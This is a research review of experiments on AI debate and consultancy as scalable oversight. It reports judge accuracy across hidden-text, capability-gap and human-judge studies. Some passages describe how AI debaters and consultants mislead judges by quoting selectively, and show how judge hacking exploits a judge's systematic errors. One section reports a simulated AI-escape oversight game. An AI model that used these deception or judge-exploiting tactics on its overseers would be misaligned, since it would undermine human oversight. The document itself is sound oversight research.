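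People scored 73% with the lists and 74% without them, which was not a significant difference. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. The same happened with later participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Several people said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support for its answer. Experts who reviewed the lists for questions the model got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

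A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers held back the main group, but the result shows that some non-experts could find the right answers by searching for themselves.

These experiments tested two simple kinds of help on two-choice questions, and neither was a debate in which the sides answered each other. They are evidence of how people treat a model they expect to be right, which is relevant to debate because a judge may well know or guess which answer the model prefers. Recchia and colleagues recommend that researchers consider open consultancy as a comparison. They knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model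 as the adviser. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments with human judges that again used assigned consultancy.

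## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text

To test debate, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't, and they need to know the answers themselves. They usually do this by hiding a text from the judge. The debaters read a long story and argue about what happens in it, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they choose to quote.

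Most of these stories come from *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice questions about long English texts (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). The question writers read each text in full, about 5,000 words or word fragments on average. Annotators working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, while human accuracy overall was 93.5%. Debate researchers usually keep two of the four answers, the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting. Michael and colleagues used only science fiction stories, so that general knowledge would not help. In 91% of their debates, the judge's initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%.

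Hiding the story from the judge is a convenient substitute for using a judge less intelligent than the debaters, though the two are different. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) notes that a judge who knows as much as the debaters can answer from its own knowledge, but a judge without the story has to use the debate. A long story also contains plausible quotations to support a wrong answer, whereas on many other question sets the models of the time often conceded when they had to defend a falsehood. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a wider difficulty in choosing tasks. Ordinary human feedback already works well on tasks that are too simple, and training by debate cannot get started on tasks that are too complex for current systems.

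### The first studies found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 people from an online crowdsourcing site, who earned a bonus for each correct answer. They had 90 seconds per question, during which they could also look at the whole story.

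| What the judge could see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and excerpts | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The ranges cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer. In every group, judges did best with the excerpts alone. In a later survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy.

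Each writer had argued without seeing the other side's case, so nobody had pointed out its weaknesses. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired ten writers to add counter-arguments, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that was carrying off a group of people. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically demand unharmed captives. The writer of the counter-argument replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's explanation that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

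This time the judges were 16 freelancers, the more accurate half of a larger group, and they had up to five minutes for each judgment. With only the story and excerpts, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time and wrongly 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they chose correctly 72.2% of the time and wrongly 20.7%. The difference was not significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure produced no benefit either.

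Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and most counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to attack. But some questions asked about things like a story's mood, where both answers could be defended to some extent.

### Human debaters and a judge without the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Between February and August 2023, they ran debates among 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team. Participants took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then alternated. In each round, the judge could comment or ask questions, and could either continue the debate or end it with a verdict. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of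 quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy only in June, after many of the debates had taken place, and the group of participants changed over time. They used partial controls to check that these changes did not account for the result.

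The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. On the researchers' scoring rule, where answering 50% at the start earns −1, judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. Judges usually picked the right answer in consultancies, but they would have scored better by answering 50% at the start. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 points of this, and the rest comes from judges being too confident when they were wrong.

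#### How consultants misled the judges

Judges believed consultants who defended the wrong answer 40% of the time. A consultant could mislead the judge without inventing anything, by quoting genuine passages that seemed to support its answer and leaving out the ones that contradicted it. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues later found the same problem in 74% of such mistakes.

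Asking questions helped in some cases, but the judge first had to guess what was missing. If a consultant offers no evidence against its own answer, there may be none, or the consultant may be hiding it. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study said this uncertainty made consultancies considerably harder to judge than debates. In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and has a reason to quote whatever the other side left out.

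#### The same experiment with GPT-4

Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the debaters and consultants, with people still judging. Accuracy did not differ significantly between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much evidence per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges when it acted as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. They could spot its badly told lies, but when it was honest, it could never fully prove that it wasn't hiding something. Adding a second speaker helps little when the consultant can't deceive the judge.

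### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues got a clearer result with language models a few months later. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another copy that had not seen the story picked the most convincing one. Debates lasted three rounds. Each argument could be at most 150 words long, or 300 for a consultant. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified.

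The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a training phase, based on how well they agreed with one another and how clearly they explained their decisions. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also acted as a judge.

| Judge | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

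The 60% for people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over it is approximate. The ten-point gain over consultancy comes from the main test. People could also tell fairly well when they were right. In debates where they could not ask questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

It is not entirely clear why GPT-4 did so much better here than in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Choosing the best of 16 arguments probably helped, but debate also beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first pilot, which used the 32,000-token version of GPT-4, as Michael and colleagues had, without that selection. Debate also won in every later pilot that compared the two methods. The two teams used different prompts, argument lengths and judges as well.

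Kenton and colleagues extended the result to two other sets of questions with hidden texts, BoolQ and a version of the science test GPQA. Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy or when answering directly, except that the weakest judge did no better with debate than when answering directly. But when the adviser could choose its answer, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. The adviser was usually right, and judges were more likely to agree with it when nobody opposed it, though they were better at catching its wrong answers in debate.

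#### The effect of more persuasive debaters

If debate is to work as a training method, the judge should become more accurate as the debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested this by creating 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models. Some wrote several versions of each argument and used the most persuasive, while others revised their arguments in response to criticism. The researchers had them debate one another, then rated their persuasiveness with the Elo system used for chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

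1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The ratings did not require an answer key because each debater argued both sides and the researchers counted only wins. With 16 versions per argument, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60. By the rating formula, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between them.

Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When two copies of the same model debated, judges were more accurate if the model had a higher rating. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, which may partly explain this. With consultants, by contrast, selecting more persuasive arguments helped those with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, so judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending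 correct answers, leaving more room to improve at deception.

Human judges were also less accurate with weaker debaters. But Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 gave very similar results with human judges, even though their ratings from model judges differed by 139 points, so what persuades a model does not always persuade a person. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters gave a smaller and less consistent gain, and that choosing the best of four arguments did not substantially change accuracy.

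This is encouraging, but picking the best of 16 arguments applies only mild pressure compared with training. The debaters had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

### Why the results differ

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Khan and colleagues, human judges |
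|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Length of debate | One argument per side | Argument and counter-argument | Judge decides; 2.7 rounds on average | Three rounds |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes | In some debates |
| Main comparison | Story and excerpts | Story and excerpts | Assigned consultancy | Assigned consultancy |
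| Effect of debate | No benefit | No significant effect | +10 points | +10 points |

Access to the story and the choice of comparison probably explain most of the difference. In the studies by Parrish and colleagues, judges who read no arguments still had the story and the excerpts chosen by both sides, so debate could add only the arguments. In the later studies, judges in consultancy had to rely on evidence selected by one adviser, who was defending the wrong answer half the time. Debate could beat a single adviser without helping judges more than excerpts from both sides would on their own.

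The accuracy figures are also closer than the headline results suggest. Excluding abstentions, judges in the two-turn study were right 78% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 81% without them. Michael and colleagues' judges reached 84% without seeing the story, although that study used different questions and more practised debaters.

Debate length seems less important. Parrish and colleagues saw no improvement from a second turn, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In Khan and colleagues' tests, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse after that. Human judges may benefit more from extra rounds. In 25% of the wrong debate verdicts in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could expose the other's lies.

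Letting the judge ask questions does not explain the difference either. Khan and colleagues tested this and found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. The result surprised the researchers, because judges can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

All four studies gave judges verified quotations, but these mattered more when the judge had no other access to the story. Khan and colleagues also ran debates with arguments only, quotations only, and both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately with quotations only and least accurately with arguments only. Without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge could not check it.

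### Finding evidence or checking reasoning

That test raises a problem for the whole design, because if judges do best when they see quotations and no arguments, debate may be helping mainly by finding the right part of the text. In the story about the alien ship, the line about questioning and examining the passengers is easy to understand but hard to find among thousands of words.

In a dispute over a step in a mathematical proof, by contrast, the judge may already have every line, so quoting one adds nothing. The judge needs to know whether that line follows from the previous ones, which a better-informed debater may find easy to see but hard to explain.

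Other evidence also suggests that much of what debate does in these experiments is find the right passage. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. *L-Eval* (2023), which used 202 QuALITY questions to test language models, found that most questions in the dataset could be answered by extracting paragraphs from the text. Michael and colleagues tried to avoid the easiest cases by leaving out questions that readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context.

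*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the design, arguing that a judge without the text has to decide on the quality of the arguments, which makes the result more sensitive to the debaters' reasoning. Michael and colleagues' results give this some support. Their human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and their human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debates, so quoting more was clearly not enough. But the result may also mean that an opponent finds more useful quotations, in which case the advantage of debate would still come from retrieving evidence.

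#### What happened when the judge could read the text

Kenton and colleagues' model judges, even the weakest, did better when they read the text than with any form of debate or consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story and 75.6% when it saw only a debate about it. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the judge's score with no help and its score with the story.

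These comparisons show how much is lost when the judge sees only the parts of a text that the debaters select, but not whether a debate would also help a judge who has read the text. The closest tests are the two studies by Parrish and colleagues, where judges had limited time with the story and the arguments did not help. Judges with several hours might have used the arguments differently. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the gains in hidden-text experiments come from retrieving evidence and not from better verification.

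### From hidden stories to superhuman systems

Some real problems resemble these experiments. An investigator may have to decide what happened from an archive that nobody has time to read, while AI systems can search all of it and quote from it. Michael and colleagues' judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing a few percent of each story, which is promising for this kind of work. Khan and colleagues caution that they have not tested questions that require a much larger body of evidence, such as the scientific literature.

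Khan and colleagues' program checked whether a quotation appeared in the story, but not whether the debater had taken it out of context. The line used to argue for bounty hunters, for example, was genuine. The method also needs a source that everyone accepts. A model may have learned something in training without being able to cite a document that proves it, and a judge can't check such a claim by matching words.

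The results are weaker evidence about systems that reason better than people. In the main model-judged experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, so the judge could reason as well as the debaters and lacked only the story. A superhuman system might produce an argument that the judge could not follow even with all the evidence. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues call the usual practice of hiding the text from the judge artificial, and argue that experiments should also use judges who are less skilled than the debaters in areas such as mathematics and logic.

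The questions were also unusually clear-cut, because Khan and colleagues kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. This makes accuracy easier to measure, but it excludes many questions on which careful people disagree about what the evidence means. In 26% of the debate mistakes they examined, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text.

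Researchers also don't know how well the best possible liar would do. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily, which would make debate look more reliable than it is. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because the reader would have to think of a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it.

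## Experiments in which the judge sees everything but is less capable

In a capability-gap experiment, the judge sees everything the debaters see but knows less or reasons less well. A debater has to get the judge to notice something the judge can already see, such as a line of code that fails on one input. This setup is closer to the problem debate is meant to solve, because a person supervising a superhuman system would often be able to read the whole proof or plan and still not know whether it was right.

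This setup is also a harder test of debate, because a judge who has the whole question may already be right most of the time, and a good argument for the wrong answer can lead the judge to abandon the right one.

### The 2024 experiments

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues used five written tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, along with three hidden-text tasks. The five open tasks used exam questions on many subjects, graduate-level science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, school mathematics problems and artificial logic puzzles. A ninth task combined college-level questions with images. Each task had 128 questions with two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models judged the written tasks.

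Debate beat assigned consultancy on the written tasks and on the image task. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable.

| Judge, written tasks with nothing hidden | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

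Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because they thought Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the systems it was judging. Even in the middle rows, the benefit was small or absent.

On the tasks with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about as accurate with open debate as with open consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate with open debate. As in the experiments with hidden texts, an opponent helped judges reject the adviser's wrong choices but made them less likely to accept its right ones.

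The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Half were about logic puzzles, which list facts such as "Fae is a cat" and ask whether a conclusion follows. In 11 of those 12 debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and in six of them the question was ambiguous.

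The judges may have made poor use of debates because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges for the task. Telling the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not help and often made them less accurate.

All four judges are weak by current standards, but results with newer judges are mixed. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Debate also improved the accuracy of human judges.

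### Five pairs of models on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some judges and not others. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where a program is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The answer is correct only if every cell is right.

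The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model, and each gave two rounds of speeches. The critic could agree with the proposer's solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
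| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |

The first gain came partly from the instructions given to the judge. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 and the debate score barely moved, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. For the last two pairs, the experiment was large enough to rule out gains above about three to five points, but not smaller ones.

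Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. The larger Qwen judge accepted a wrong program in 16.0% of all cases with consultancy and in 8.7% with debate. Since about 26% of the programs were wrong, it accepted roughly 60% of the wrong ones with consultancy and a third with debate. The corresponding falls for the two logic judges were 10.0 and 9.2 points. Rejections of right answers changed little.

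This happened with one programming problem, where the task was to build a tree, a branching diagram that starts from one root node. The program receives the number of nodes, *n*, and a target total, *s*. Each node's count is the number of nodes in the part of the tree made up of that node and everything below it, and the counts must add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. With three nodes, for example, the root counts three and the others count one each, for a total of five. But the proposed program rejected only targets smaller than *n*, so it would try to build a three-node tree with a total of three.

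Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected the program. The judge didn't have to solve the whole problem, because the critic had found a small claim the judge could check.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

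Two of the five debaters didn't help as critics, even though all five were better at checking answers than at producing them. The five solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone and correctly classified 76% to 91% of proposed solutions.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the answer. The critic was better in the three successful pairs, but the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

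The second condition is that the judge must check the criticism against the problem instead of taking it on trust. The researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. With a critic present, the three judges that debate helped checked in 91–100% of verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person verified Claude's labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

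In one of the gpt-oss debates, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right output was 1. The critic raised this case, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Critics make things up too. They objected to a correct program in 3.0–10.7% of the code debates, compared with at most 1.7% for the logic puzzles. One critic traced a program by hand, left out the step that updates a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed to the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge who can't run the program might well believe the critic.

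#### How much the evidence supports the conditions

The two conditions are a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both held in all three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account of the work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write that debate helped when the judge was "above a capabilities threshold", which also fits the five results.

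The judges also added little to what the critics already knew. In the three successful pairs, in the order of the table, the judges were wrong 12%, 8% and 19% of the time. Copying the critic's verdict every time would have given error rates of about 11%, 9% and 22%. A judge's own checking would matter more if the critic were trying to deceive it, but these critics were ordinary models that won by assessing the answer correctly. The experiment therefore shows that weak judges can use a better-informed critic, but provides much less evidence about whether they can resist a dishonest one.

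The argument between proposer and critic also contributed little. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, it reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94–99% of cases in the successful pairs, at about a quarter to a half of the cost per question. Elasky and colleagues caution that later rounds may still be useful in training. But for labelling a single answer, their results support asking for one independent critique, which is much simpler than debate. On the code problems, adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution, instead of a critic, produced no significant gain for the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

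Results like these also depend on a reliable answer key. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate and only 30% without one. The team traced this to the benchmark and found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, so no working program could pass it. The researchers also ruled out mathematics problems graded only on the final answer, because models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense. A critic could find a real flaw in the reasoning and still be marked wrong for rejecting the answer.

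### Letting the debaters change their minds

If a weak judge struggles to decide between two opposing experts, the experts can try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took this idea from human mediation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then answers the question.

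The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two debating models started with the right answer. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right only about 20% of the time without help.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
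| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

On average, the debates helped judges only by narrowing the options to two. Judges scored far above their unaided 20% with debate, but a judge who picked at random between the two models' answers would have scored 50%.

Disagreement resolution did better, but not because the judges judged better. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607, so accuracy depended almost entirely on which model switched to the other's answer. Always choosing the better model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution, although a judge might not know which model was better.

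Which method worked better also depended on how strong the judge was. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges on each set of questions by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn from watching the two sides attack each other's arguments. These figures come only from the pairing of GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.

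The method assumes that both models are honestly looking for the truth. When they agree on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the judge has no opposing case to consider and almost always accepts it. Jiang and colleagues argue that dishonest models would also be a problem for debate. But in a debate, each side at least has a reason to expose the other's dishonesty.

### How success changes as the gap grows

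Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how large a gap in ability oversight can bridge. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tried to get past an overseer. In the debate game, the overseer was the judge. The other games involved finding a hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, spotting malicious code, and stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

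They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks the next, and so on. The chain succeeds only if every step does. For a total gap of 400 points, at which the Elo formula would have the stronger model preferred about 91% of the time, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were:

| Game | Estimated success |
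|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap grew. Debate's apparent lead means little, because a judge who flips a coin wins half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. Engels and colleagues point out that the debate figure levels off at about 50%. The models in the study spanned only 274 points, so the 400-point figures are projections from fitted lines.

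More encouragingly, judges did better as their own general ability rose, while stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. A wide gap in ability may therefore be less of a problem if it comes from strong debaters than from a weak judge. However, the main debate results came from only 20 questions about common misconceptions, with nothing hidden from the judge. The debaters were also following instructions to oppose each other, not working together to deceive the judge.

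### Is there a middle range where debate works?

Together, these experiments suggest that criticism helps a judge only if the judge is worse than the critic at assessing answers but can still follow the criticism.

The best evidence for the first limit comes from an additional test by Elasky and colleagues. They kept the code debates unchanged and replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the debaters' model.

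| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9, not significant |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one when there was no critic, but no better when there was one. Debate scores stayed at about 0.84, which suggests that the critic's ability limited the scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro's poor result as a judge of its own debates in 2024 also suggests this.

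There is less evidence for the second limit. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it. Qwen3-4B gained nothing, but its critic was hardly better than the judge, so a more capable critic might have helped. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was right after 64% and 69% of the debates on graduate science questions, depending on the debaters, while Gemma-3-4B was right after 50% and 47%. It looks as though GPT-4o-mini could follow the arguments and Gemma-3-4B couldn't. Yet on the hardest set of questions, both judges were right less than half the time after debate, and GPT-4o-mini did worse than Gemma-3-4B, so whether a judge is strong enough seems to depend on the question too.

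The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and debater is a poor predictor of whether debate helps. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but debate helped only the Qwen judge. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50 points lower than its debater at solving puzzles and still gained 14 points from debate. This may be because a model can easily test a proposed rule for an ARC puzzle against the examples, even if it could never have found the rule itself. The benefit of debate depends on how well the judge can check a specific objection and how much better the critic is than the judge at finding one.

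The limits may also depend on the rules of the debate. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in 2026, a weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round of rebuttal made up for it.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing debate on a small sample with known answers before relying on it for a new kind of task, to see whether the critic classifies the sample better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. A software company could do this with programs it has already tested. No such sample exists for questions beyond human ability, so people would have to run the test on easier questions and assume the result carries over. That assumption becomes riskier as the debaters improve, because human judges will not improve at the same rate.

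## How human judges decide, and what misleads them

Every debate ends with a judge who has to get at least one claim right, even if it is a small one. How much damage a judge's mistakes do depends largely on whether a debater can predict them.

Unpredictable mistakes average out. If three people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time. With 101 such people, it is right about 98% of the time. But adding more votes or training debates does not correct an error that every judge makes.

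The prime-counting game shows how a debater could use this. Suppose a judge can correctly tell whether each number from 1 to 100 is prime, except 91, which they think is prime (it is 7 × 13). On numbers picked at random, this judge is right 99% of the time. There are 25 primes in the range, but Alice claims 26 and counts 91 as the extra one. Bob plays perfectly, repeatedly choosing the half of the remaining range where her count is wrong, until only 91 is left. The judge then rules for Alice, who can win this way every time.

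Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris et al. consider it crucial to know how a judge does on the worst claim a debater could steer towards, not just on an average one. Kenton and colleagues have already seen judge hacking emerge during training.

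Experiments with people mostly measure average performance. They show how well people judge to begin with and some of the weaknesses that a trained debater might find.

### Debates about ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge claims about ten technical topics, with no hidden text. Each person first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Most then answered a more specific question before and after reading a debate or questioning a single adviser. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal so they could see people change their minds in both directions.

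| | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Accuracy improved significantly after debate (p = 0.028) and fell slightly, but not significantly, after consultancy, but these results do not establish that debate beat consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards, 53 of 92 people were right in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group, which is not a significant difference on a standard test of two proportions (p ≈ 0.25). The changes in accuracy differ more clearly, by about 19 points (p ≈ 0.03 on a rough test), but that comparison favours the debate group because it started lower.

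A final accuracy of 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from coin-flipping with only 92 people. Participants in two further experiments also read a debate and answered alone before going on to a group discussion. Across all three experiments, 48% of the 324 participants were right before the debate and 59% afterwards, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. This is better evidence that debate helped, and the participants' initial accuracy was close to that of the consultancy group. However, the difference in final accuracy between these 324 people and the consultancy group is not statistically significant.

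People changed their minds more often after consultancy than after debate, but they switched to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one. They also became much more confident, so anyone who went by their own confidence would have thought the adviser had helped a lot.

Prior beliefs still affected accuracy after the debate. In the main debate group, people who started with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy on the specific question, so most of them ended up wrong. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among those who started with the right belief.

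One of the debates suggests why accuracy remained so low. The honest debater said that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that a US ban had restricted an existing market. Its opponent replied that research had failed to produce a reliable supersonic airliner, so no functional market existed to ban. A reader who has heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but anyone else sees two confident, contradictory accounts, and the researchers had told participants not to look anything up. In the experiments with hidden stories, where people reached 84% and 88% accuracy, software confirmed that the debaters' quotations were genuine, but judges of the technology debates had no equivalent check.

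After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about US policy might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These 89 people were right 58% of the time, about as often as people asked about the claim they had seen debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but 58% was not significantly above chance, and the true difference between the two groups could be well over ten points in either direction.

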